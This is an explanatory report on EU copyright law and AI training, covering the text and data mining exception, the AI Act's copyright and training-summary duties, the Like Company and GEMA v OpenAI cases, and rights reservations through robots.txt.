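# Copyright, text and data mining and training-data transparency under the EU AI Act

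## The text and data mining exception and whether it covers AI training

Companies train large language models and image generators on very large collections of text, pictures and sound, much of it copied from the web and a good part of it under copyright. In the European Union, the legality of this copying depends mainly on a 2019 rule that lets anyone copy works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital text and data, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, builds its own copyright provisions on this rule. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers training generative models at all. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled on the question, though one of its advisers gave his view in November 2026.

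### The exception and its conditions

Authors have a reproduction right, which lets them authorise or prohibit the copying of their works. Under Article 2 of the EU's 2001 directive on copyright in the information society, this right covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", whether of a whole work or a part of one. A crawler that downloads a web page therefore makes a copy, as does a program that holds the page in memory for processing. Performers, record producers and film producers have similar rights, called related rights, and press publishers have had one since 2019. Copying without the rightsholder's permission is infringement unless an exception applies.

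Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the Copyright Directive) created two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, that mine text and data for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out of it, and contracts cannot override it. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against a photographer whose picture had been copied by LAION, a non-profit association, while it was compiling a free dataset of image links and captions. The court held that the German version of Article 3 covered the copying.

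Article 4 allows anyone to mine for any purpose, including profit, so it is the exception that a commercial AI developer needs. It applies only if the developer has lawful access to the content and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the use. Lawful access covers pages that are free to read on the open web and databases the developer subscribes to, but the developer may not get around a paywall. For online content, the directive mentions machine-readable means of reserving the use, but what counts as a valid reservation is disputed. If both conditions are met, the developer owes the rightsholder nothing, though it may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. If either condition is not met, it needs a licence.

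The legislature wrote these rules before the public had tools such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, and much of the later argument is about how much that timing should matter. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, noted the timing in an opinion that also asked the European Commission to look for ways to pay creators.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act leaves the exceptions unchanged but adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under Article 53(1)(c), every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it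 used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. Both duties also apply to providers of open-source models, who are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties.

Recital 105, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes text and data mining as a technique that developers may use extensively to gather and analyse training material. It adds that they need authorisation once a rightsholder has reserved the use. Recital 106 extends the duty to have a copyright policy to providers who train their models outside the EU. Under Recital 107, the training-data summary should be broad in scope, without technical detail, so that rightsholders can use it to enforce their rights while providers keep their trade secrets.

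Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to take corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for amending the Act dealt mainly with delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems and did not propose changing either copyright duty.

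These provisions only make sense if Article 4 has something to do with training, since a duty to respect reservations would be odd if the exception they belong to did not apply. Supporters of a broad reading rely on this argument, which is fair but not conclusive. The Act does not directly address the scope of the exception, and a recital in a 2024 regulation cannot by itself settle the meaning of a 2019 directive. Axel Voss, who drafted the European Parliament's report on the subject, called the Act's reference to the Copyright Directive "inadequate".

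### Whether training is mining

*Like Company v Google* (case C-250/25) is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals funded by advertising, is suing Google before a court in Budapest. It alleges that Google used the portals' articles to train the models behind its chatbot Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, it included the dimensions of a pool, which the article had never mentioned. Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, which covers the online use of press publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

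The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions. Two are about the chatbot's answers. The other two are about whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his Opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a solution before the Court's judges deliberate. The judges usually follow these opinions but do not have to, and AFP's *IA* (2026) put the judgment about six months away. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the questions on training. Szpunar finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication, the only thing the press publishers' right protects against. He therefore considers the questions hypothetical,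 and the Court does not rule on hypothetical questions.

He answers them anyway, for completeness, but warns that on these points he will sometimes give "a provisional view only", which he may refine in later cases. He thinks Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. The European Copyright Society had also urged the Court to be careful with this case, saying that the facts in the reference were unclear. João Pedro Quintais, who helped to draft that comment, notes in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) that Hungarian courts have since referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26). If the Court follows Szpunar on admissibility, its judgment in *Like Company* will not give a binding answer on training.

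The argument that Article 4 covers AI training has three premises: training involves copying works; the copying is done for the kind of automated analysis described in Article 2(2); and the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions, does not prevent the exception from applying.

Training involves copying, which is the easiest part of the question to settle. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German law blog, a developer usually copies the works into a dataset, formats them and processes them during training and testing. The 2001 directive defines reproduction so widely that it is hard to see how a developer could do this without copying in the legal sense. Szpunar agrees that training involves reproduction, and he considers the trained model separately. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can delete its dataset after training, but anything copied into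 the model is passed on whenever the model is distributed.

Training a language model closely fits the definition of text and data mining in Article 2(2), because the process is automated, works on digital text and yields correlations. Software splits the text into short units called tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the weights reflect which words tend to follow which, and in what contexts. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, argues that collecting lawfully accessible data into a corpus, and copying it while developing an algorithm that estimates probabilities, is mining as the directive defines it. Szpunar reaches the same conclusion from the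 exception's wording, context and purpose.

In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Nicola Lucchi disagrees, mainly because of the exception's purpose. On this view, the legislature meant to allow the extraction of information from works, as when a researcher searches thousands of articles for a link between a gene and a disease. A generative model, by contrast, takes in the expression of works (their phrasing, style and composition) and produces new expression that may compete with them. Applying an exception made for analysis to such a model extends it beyond its purpose, which Lucchi describes as a mismatch between training practices and the law.

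The definition offers little support for this objection. Article 2(2) sets no condition on what the miner will do with the patterns, and the legislature deliberately extended Article 4 beyond research. To follow Lucchi, a court would have to read a limit into the text. It could do so, because EU courts habitually interpret copyright exceptions narrowly, but the AI Act makes that harder because in 2024 the legislature knew about generative models and still referred their providers to Article 4(3).

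Critics have a better argument in the three-step test, which comes from international copyright treaties. The test applies to mining through Article 7(2) of the Copyright Directive, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* calls the "backdoor" for declaring the exceptions inapplicable to generative AI. An exception must meet all three conditions: it may apply only in "certain special cases", it must not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work", and it must not "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rightholder". The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that no mining exception covers the whole of AI training in every instance, and that the test would rule out an exception that did.

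The hard part is normal exploitation, roughly the ways rightsholders ordinarily earn money from their works. Newspapers, publishers and record companies now sell licences for AI training, and if such licensing is normal exploitation, then free copying interferes with it. A defender of Article 4 can reply that a publisher who wants to sell licences can reserve its rights, after which nobody may mine its works for free, so the exception affects only rightsholders who have not objected. That reply depends on the reservation working in practice. If a novelist has no practical way to reserve her rights in copies of her book that other people have put online, or cannot find out whether a developer respected her wishes, the reservation gives her little protection.

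Szpunar finds that the test does not require a different reading of the exception, because training is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation, and causes no unreasonable prejudice. But he holds developers to Article 4's own conditions. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises the passage as barring developers from harvesting obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and from getting around technical protection. This limit is substantial because many developers have used pirated book collections.

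Szpunar thinks the chatbot's answer may infringe copyright if the chatbot accessed an article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article, and he doubts that the dolphin summary meets his test for infringement.

### Song lyrics inside a model

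The most serious court setback for AI developers in Europe so far concerns what remains in a model after training. GEMA, the German society that licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA on the main points.

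The court reasoned that if a short prompt reliably brings out a text, the text must be fixed somewhere in the model. The lyrics existed there only as numbers spread over the model's weights, but the judges counted this as reproduction because reproduction "in any form" includes forms that people can perceive only with a machine. The court therefore found that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the chatbot's answers were further copies. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the answers.

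OpenAI relied on the German version of Article 4. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes in assembling and preparing its training data. It refused to extend the exception to lyrics that stay in the model, because a stored lyric is not information about the lyric and storing it serves no analysis. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, a law firm's survey of the case law, gives the general rule that the exception applies only to copies made for the purpose of mining.

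*Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that memorisation is an unintended error, which the law can treat as incidental inclusion, like a painting in the background of a film scene. The Munich court did not accept this defence. The comparison is weak for popular lyrics, because a model memorises a text mostly when it appears many times in the training data, and a developer can foresee that famous songs will. The comparison is stronger for a stray sentence that nobody could have predicted the model would memorise.

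So the Munich ruling and Szpunar's Opinion are closer than they look. A court could accept both that training is text and data mining and that a model which holds whole works infringes copyright. The exception would then protect developers only as far as they limit memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from the training data. The Munich judges did not have to decide how much of a work a model must hold before it counts as a copy, because the nine songs were returned almost in full. Their judgment was open to appeal when they delivered it, and it does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

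### Training abroad, selling in Europe

Most of the large models sold in Europe come from companies that train them elsewhere. Suppose a French novelist publishes chapters on her own website and attaches a valid reservation. An American company's crawler copies the site to servers in Virginia. The company trains a model there in 2026 and sells access to it in Paris.

The training probably did not infringe EU copyright, because copyright is territorial and each country's law governs the acts that take place on its soil. The copies in Virginia fall under American law, so their legality depends on whether the training was fair use, and a reservation under Article 4(3) has no legal force of its own there. The novelist has a claim over copying in Europe if the company ran its crawler from a European data centre, or if the chatbot gives users in Paris recognisable passages of her novel. If the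 model has memorised those passages and the company hosts it in France, she can also use the Munich court's reasoning to argue that the model itself is a copy on French soil.

A more radical possibility came up when the Court of Justice heard *Like Company*. Andrés Guadamuz of the University of Sussex found one line of Szpunar's questioning "particularly problematic". In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026), he describes his concern that training might be lawful where it took place and still infringe elsewhere. A developer could then comply with every law in force at its data centre and be liable in Europe for the same act. Szpunar's Opinion has a separate subsection on whether EU law can protect against training outside the Union, but it is in the hypothetical part, and the judges can decide the case without addressing it. For chatbot answers, he considers the press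 publishers' right compatible with territoriality, and the relevant place is the EU territory where the public receives the answers.

According to recital 106, the company's copyright policy had to respect her reservation. Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the policy duty, wherever the copying for training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards abroad. The duty works like a product standard, such as the safety rules an imported toy must meet even though it was made in another country. However, the duty is to have a policy and apply it, so one overlooked website is weaker evidence of a breach than a crawler that ignores reservations altogether.

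The company can argue that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and so imposes no duty in Virginia if that law does not apply there. A recital can help to interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the article lacks. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) discussed in June 2025 whether this conflict could be resolved. The better answer is probably that the duty applies outside the EU, because the article specifically requires the policy to cover respect for reservations, and this requirement would have very little effect if it stopped at the EU's borders when most training happens beyond them. No court has yet tested either reading.

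Copyright and the policy duty also have different enforcers. The novelist can sue for copyright infringement in a national court and ask for damages and an injunction, if she can identify an act that EU copyright covers. Only the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the policy duty. It can demand to see the policy and can fine the company, but under recital 108 it should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The novelist would not receive the fine, and the Act gives her no claim to compensation for a bad policy. She may therefore be unable to recover anything in court even though the company ignored a reservation it was obliged to respect. Parliament has asked the Commission to close this gap by applying EU copyright law to every generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

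## Reserving rights and the provider's copyright policy

A commercial developer may copy a work for free unless the rightsholder has made a valid rights reservation. Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive requires the reservation to be express and made "in an appropriate manner", and gives machine-readable means as an example for content on the open web. Recital 18 is stricter, treating machine-readable means as the only appropriate ones for online content, though it counts a website's terms and conditions among them. For other works, such as a printed novel that a developer buys and scans, a simple declaration can be enough.

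A valid online reservation therefore has to be express, come from the rightsholder, and take a form that software can process.

### What counts as a valid reservation

Blocking crawlers in robots.txt is the safest way to reserve rights. The file sits at a fixed address on a website and lists the pages that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should not fetch. Cornelißen reports that Advocate General Szpunar, in his Opinion in *Like Company*, names robots.txt as a common means of reservation and also accepts Google-Extended. A website can block Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep its pages out of Gemini's training without blocking Google's search crawler. Google describes it as a "standalone product token" that works for a whole site, a directory or a single page. It applies only to Google's products, so a publisher who wants to keep everyone out must also block other companies' crawlers.

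A robots.txt block may not always count as an "express" reservation of rights. Website operators have long used the file for reasons unrelated to copyright, such as keeping duplicate pages out of search results, and an instruction not to fetch a page does not mention mining. The meaning of a block is clear when it targets a crawler that a company uses only for training, but a general block on all crawlers, written years before anyone trained a chatbot, is less obviously an express reservation.

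Plain-language terms of use are much less certain to count as a reservation. The leading case is *Kneschke v LAION*, which the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed in 2024. LAION had taken a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website for a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. In 2021 the site's terms prohibited using automated programs for activities such as indexing, scraping and caching. The regional court leaned towards accepting this as a reservation, but decided the case on the research exception.

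On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on two grounds, according to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. LAION could rely on the research exception, which no reservation can override, and also on the general exception, because the reservation was invalid. The court accepted that the law prescribes no particular format for a reservation, but held that a machine must be able to understand it, and in 2021 software could not reliably understand ordinary prose. The terms also did not mention text and data mining, so a crawler would have had to infer the prohibition from the wording. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, takes the judgment to mean that automated systems must be able to find, interpret and apply a reservation reliably.

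The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That court could rule for LAION on the research exception alone, without addressing what form a reservation of rights must take.

Other national courts have disagreed on the point, in cases that did not involve AI training. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, an Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation, while a Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban on scraping or data mining in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough. The Danish judges did not require the rightsholder to put anything in robots.txt, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup*.

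Szpunar's position falls between these. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks that terms of use can suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This is compatible with the Hamburg judgment because both tests depend on the technology of the day, so wording that failed in 2021 could pass in 2026. A company that sells a contract-summarising model will struggle to persuade a judge that its software cannot read a terms page. It has a better argument where the terms are vague. For example, even a lawyer could not say for certain whether "no commercial use" covers mining.

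A copy on someone else's site raises a different problem. Suppose the French novelist blocks every AI crawler on her own website, and a fan posts two of her chapters on a blog that blocks none. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of *works*, which suggests that her reservation covers the chapters wherever they appear. But a crawler that visits the blog finds no sign of the reservation, so it is hardly machine-readable there. The developer probably has the stronger argument under the Hamburg court's test, though the novelist can still argue that the fan's copy was unlawful and that the developer therefore had no lawful access to it. That argument will not help her if the other copy is licensed, such as an extract in a magazine.

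A rightsholder is better off if another site hosting her work reserves rights. The Hamburg appeal court accepted that a stock agency's reservation could in principle benefit the photographer, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* notes, and rejected the reservation only because of its form. A rightsholder can therefore use each new licence to require the licensee to block AI crawlers, although this does not change licences she has already granted.

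Copies made before a rightsholder adds a reservation were lawful at the time, and Article 4(2) lets the developer keep them for as long as the mining requires. The developer needs permission to crawl the work again. The directive does not settle whether the developer also needs permission to train next year's model on last year's dataset. Training makes new copies, so the rightsholder can argue that each run has to respect the reservations in force on that day. The developer can reply that the mining is still going on and that the directive permits it to keep its corpus for this purpose. Removing a single novel from a finished model is difficult, so in practice a late reservation protects mainly against future crawls.

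heise's *AI Training* reports that the Hamburg judgment divides the burden of proof between the rightsholder, who has to provide the machine-readable reservation, and the user, who has to prove compliance with it. Rightsholders therefore have good reason to keep dated copies of their robots.txt files.

### The Code of Practice's copyright chapter

The AI Act does not list what belongs in a provider's copyright policy, but the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out five measures in its copyright chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show the AI Office that it has met its duty to have a copyright policy. Signing does not give it immunity in court, since the chapter states that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Smaller companies may do less where a measure has to be proportionate.

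Measure 1.1 commits signatories to write their copyright policy down in a single document, keep it current, carry it out and assign responsibility for it within the company. They do not have to publish the policy, and the chapter only encourages them to publish a summary, so rightsholders may never see the full document.

Measure 1.2 limits what signatories' crawlers may collect. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites. The second promise does not cover pirate sites that no authority has yet listed, although the general law still applies to them. The measure covers only web crawling, so pirated books that a company downloads through a file-sharing network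 are also subject only to the general law.

Measure 1.3, the most important for reservations, commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They must also respect other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. Plain-language terms of use meet neither condition. The measure expressly preserves a rightsholder's freedom to reserve rights in "any appropriate manner", so a provider could comply fully with the Code, ignore a ban in a website's terms, and lose in a court that takes the Danish view.

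The commitment applies to crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. Many developers also train on datasets compiled by third parties such as LAION. For these datasets, the chapter notes only that copyright law continues to apply, and does not commit the signatory to any particular check. This is a large gap, because whoever downloads such a dataset never sees the robots.txt files of the original sites.

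Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how they handle reservations, and let rightsholders receive automatic updates. The chapter is weaker on search engines. A newspaper may fear that blocking AI training will reduce its traffic from Google or Bing, but the measure only encourages companies that run search engines to prevent this.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories adopt "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that infringe by reproducing training content. They also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. The measure applies whether the provider builds its own chatbot or supplies the model to another company. A provider could probably satisfy it with a filter that stops a chatbot from printing song lyrics, but the lyrics would remain in the model's weights, and the Munich court treated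 lyrics stored there as infringing copies in themselves.

Finally, Measure 1.5 requires signatories to provide a contact point and a way for rightsholders and their representative organisations to complain electronically. Signatories promise to deal with complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but the chapter sets no deadline and provides for no outside review or compensation. The mechanism covers only complaints about breaches of the Code, so a rightsholder who wants payment has to seek it elsewhere.

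When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and the French company Mistral had signed the whole Code. Meta had refused to sign any of it, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither American developer had signed the copyright chapter. Both must still have a copyright policy, and Article 53(4) requires them to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. They can choose their own methods, but they cannot rely on the Code if the AI Office finds those methods inadequate.

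### The limits of robots.txt

The Code relies on robots.txt, a protocol designed in 1994 to manage crawler traffic. Its rules do not technically block crawlers that ignore them. When the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formally specified the protocol in 2022, it stated that these rules are not a form of access authorisation.

Robots.txt applies to locations rather than works, which is the deeper difficulty for copyright. A photograph may appear on the photographer's portfolio, in a newspaper, on a stock agency's site and in many social media posts, and each site has its own robots.txt file that only its operator can edit. A photographer who shows her work on Instagram cannot change Instagram's file, and Instagram may have its own commercial reasons for allowing some crawlers and blocking others.

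If the platform does block them, she may be able to rely on the block. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains that the first-instance court let the photographer invoke a reservation made by a non-exclusive licensee, and users commonly grant platforms that kind of licence. But she cannot control whether the platform keeps the block in place.

An IETF group on AI preferences has been working on part of the problem since early 2025. Its drafts define a shared vocabulary that would let a publisher permit search indexing but refuse AI training. The preference could be stated in a new line in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with each file. Publishers would then not have to keep up with the names of dozens of crawlers. Both methods would still require action by whoever runs the server.

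In November 2026 Cornelißen reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not cover grounding, in which a chatbot fetches current pages to answer a question. It would therefore do little for a publisher such as Like Company, whose strongest complaint is about the chatbot's answers.

In December 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on which reservation protocols to include in a list of generally agreed formats. The list matters because signatories commit, under Measure 1.3, to following generally agreed protocols. Some candidates attach to the work itself, such as metadata embedded in an image file. Unlike robots.txt, metadata stays with the file when someone copies it, but many platforms remove it on upload and screenshots don't preserve it.

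A registry of fingerprints, which the Commission has also been studying, would avoid that weakness. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a work's content. A resized photograph or compressed recording has a fingerprint similar to the original's. Rightsholders would register the fingerprints of works they want to reserve, and developers would compare their data with the registry before training. Developers could then recognise the novelist's chapters on the fan's blog or in a dataset compiled by somebody else. They could also repeat the check before training each new model to catch later reservations.

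A registry would require every rightsholder to sign up, including amateurs who have never heard of it, and someone would have to decide who owns a work when two people claim it. Matching is harder for short extracts and translations than for complete recordings. Checking a dataset the size of LAION's would take billions of comparisons, which is feasible for Google but a burden for a university spin-off. Even so, a registry is the only one of these proposals that deals with copies the rightsholder does not control. Parliament favours an opt-out list run by the EU.

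### Whether crawlers obey

The signals that websites send work only if crawlers read them. Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of Duke University web logs, covering 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. They also ran controlled experiments with robots.txt files of varying strictness. Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

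The experiment is more informative than a count of forbidden visits because the researchers controlled the instructions and could watch the bots' behaviour change. But it covers only one American university, and a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser is hard to attribute to any company. AI search crawlers also mostly fetch pages to answer users' questions, so their behaviour is weak evidence about crawling for training data.

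TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests to its customers' websites in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. The rise is steep enough to take seriously, although TollBit profits when publishers worry about scraping and its customers are not a random sample of the web.

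A log entry that shows a named crawler on a forbidden page is useful evidence that the developer made a copy without the protection of Article 4. It does not show that the copy was used to train a model, and rightsholders whose work appears on other people's sites have no logs to consult. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar says rightsholders can use the training summary that the AI Act requires to check whether a developer respected their reservation.

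## The public summary of training content

Rightsholders can use a training summary to check whether their opt-outs were respected only if it includes information about their own works. The AI Act does not specify how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary must be. Under recital 107, the summary should help rightsholders enforce their rights while leaving out technical detail and protecting trade secrets.

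These aims conflict because copyright applies to particular works. A photographer who reads that a company trained its model on "publicly available images" learns nothing she could use in a claim. But the company may have spent years working out which sources improve a model, and a full list would help its competitors.

The recital suggests a compromise in which the provider names its main data collections and describes the rest in prose. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, turns this into a form that every provider must use. Providers have to give the most detail about data that is already public and the least about data under licence. They do not have to list individual works or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

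### The Commission's template

The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and all content, whether or not copyright protects it. It does not have to cover pages that a chatbot fetches while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them. A publisher in Like Company's position would therefore learn little from the summary about the copying involved in producing a chatbot's answers.

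The first part covers general information. The provider identifies itself and the model, names any earlier model that the model is based on, and gives the date the model went on the EU market. It ticks a size range for each kind of content. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

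The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges. The top range for text already conveys little. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same range as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

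The second part, on data sources, matters most to rightsholders. It begins with public datasets, which are compiled by third parties and free for anyone to download. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is the best-known example. The provider must name, and where possible link to, every "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the provider used for the same kind of content, measured after filtering. The provider may not split a dataset to get below this threshold. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

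For licensed data, the provider says only whether it has agreements with rightsholders or their representatives, and whether those agreements cover text, images, video or audio. The Commission asks for so little on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. A newspaper group that sells access to its archive is a party, but a freelance journalist whose articles are in the archive may know nothing about the sale. Providers have to name other private datasets only if those datasets are publicly known.

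If the provider crawled the web itself or had someone else do so, it must name the crawlers, say how they behave at paywalls and robots.txt files, give the collection period, and describe the kinds of sites they visited. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped and used, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A domain means an address such as example.com, so the list does not identify individual pages or works.

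The remaining headings cover user data, synthetic data and everything else. Providers say whether they trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from their other products, such as an email service. If they trained on the output of other AI models, they name any that are on the market. If one of those models is unreleased, they may have to describe that model's training data, because a company could otherwise avoid disclosing content by passing it through an unreleased model first. Books that the provider scanned itself belong under "other sources".

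The third part covers processing. The provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes what it did to respect rights reservations, including the protocols followed by third parties that supplied its datasets. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, which can include unauthorised copies of protected works.

The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. If it later trains the model on new data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies somebody else's model enough to become a provider itself reports only the data it added and names the original model. The original's training data is therefore documented only if the original has its own summary. Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to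 publish one, so for now the only summary available for a modified model may cover just the final, much smaller round of training.

### What three rightsholders would learn

If a large provider crawls 1,000,000 domains and uses content from all of them, it has to list 10 per cent, or 100,000. A start-up that does the same has to list only 1,000, because a small company lists either 5 per cent of the domains (here 50,000) or 1,000, whichever is lower. The cap of 1,000 applies to any small company that crawls more than 20,000 domains.

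A regional newspaper with a long online archive ranks 5,000th by amount of content. It appears on the large provider's list but not the start-up's. From the large provider, it learns which crawler visited its site and over what period, but not which articles the provider copied. If the newspaper had blocked that crawler before the period began, the listing is strong evidence that the provider ignored the block. If it added the block during that period, it cannot tell whether the copying happened before or after.

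A photographer's own website, which holds 300 pictures, ranks 700,000th, so neither company lists it. Its absence does not show that her pictures went unused, because the large provider left out 900,000 domains whose content it used. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether their content on a particular domain was scraped and used. Answering is voluntary, and the Commission sets no deadline. An answer would also help her only with her own website. If a social network appears on the list, she still cannot tell whether the provider took her pictures from it.

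A photographer's rank in the list depends on how size is measured. Three hundred high-resolution photographs take up more bytes than thousands of pages of text but contain hardly any words. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the template doesn't make clear which measure to use, or whether providers should take the top 10% for each kind of content or overall. The Commission asks for a list that is representative across the different kinds, which leaves providers a good deal of choice.

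A novelist whose book is in a pirated dataset will not find it through the domain list, so she depends on the provider naming the dataset. Suppose the large provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, so that its threshold for naming a dataset is 300 billion. A pirated collection of 200,000 novels, at 120,000 tokens each, comes to 24 billion tokens, or 0.24% of the total, and the provider can cover it with a general description. A start-up that used 500 billion tokens of public text would have to name the same collection, because its threshold is only 15 billion. Under the 3% rule, the more public data a company uses, the larger a dataset can be without being named. Even if the provider names the collection, the novelist has to find out whether her book is in it.

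The summary could also omit the newspaper. The domain rule covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf, so if the large provider had taken the newspaper's articles from Common Crawl, it would have to name Common Crawl but not the domains in it.

### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the first systematic assessment of published summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They used ordinary search engines and AI search tools, then looked by hand through model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries, then used an index of open-source AI to find smaller providers.

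By 12 January 2026 the researchers had five documents to assess. Publishers had labelled four of them as public summaries. The fifth was a file in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and its structure resembled the template. The researchers included it because a member of the public who found it would probably take it for the summary.

The study divided the template into 242 metrics, each a small test such as whether the provider had given contact details. An evaluator scored each metric as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second person checked the scores. Important questions carried more weight. The transparency score combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combined accessibility and ease of comprehension.

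| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

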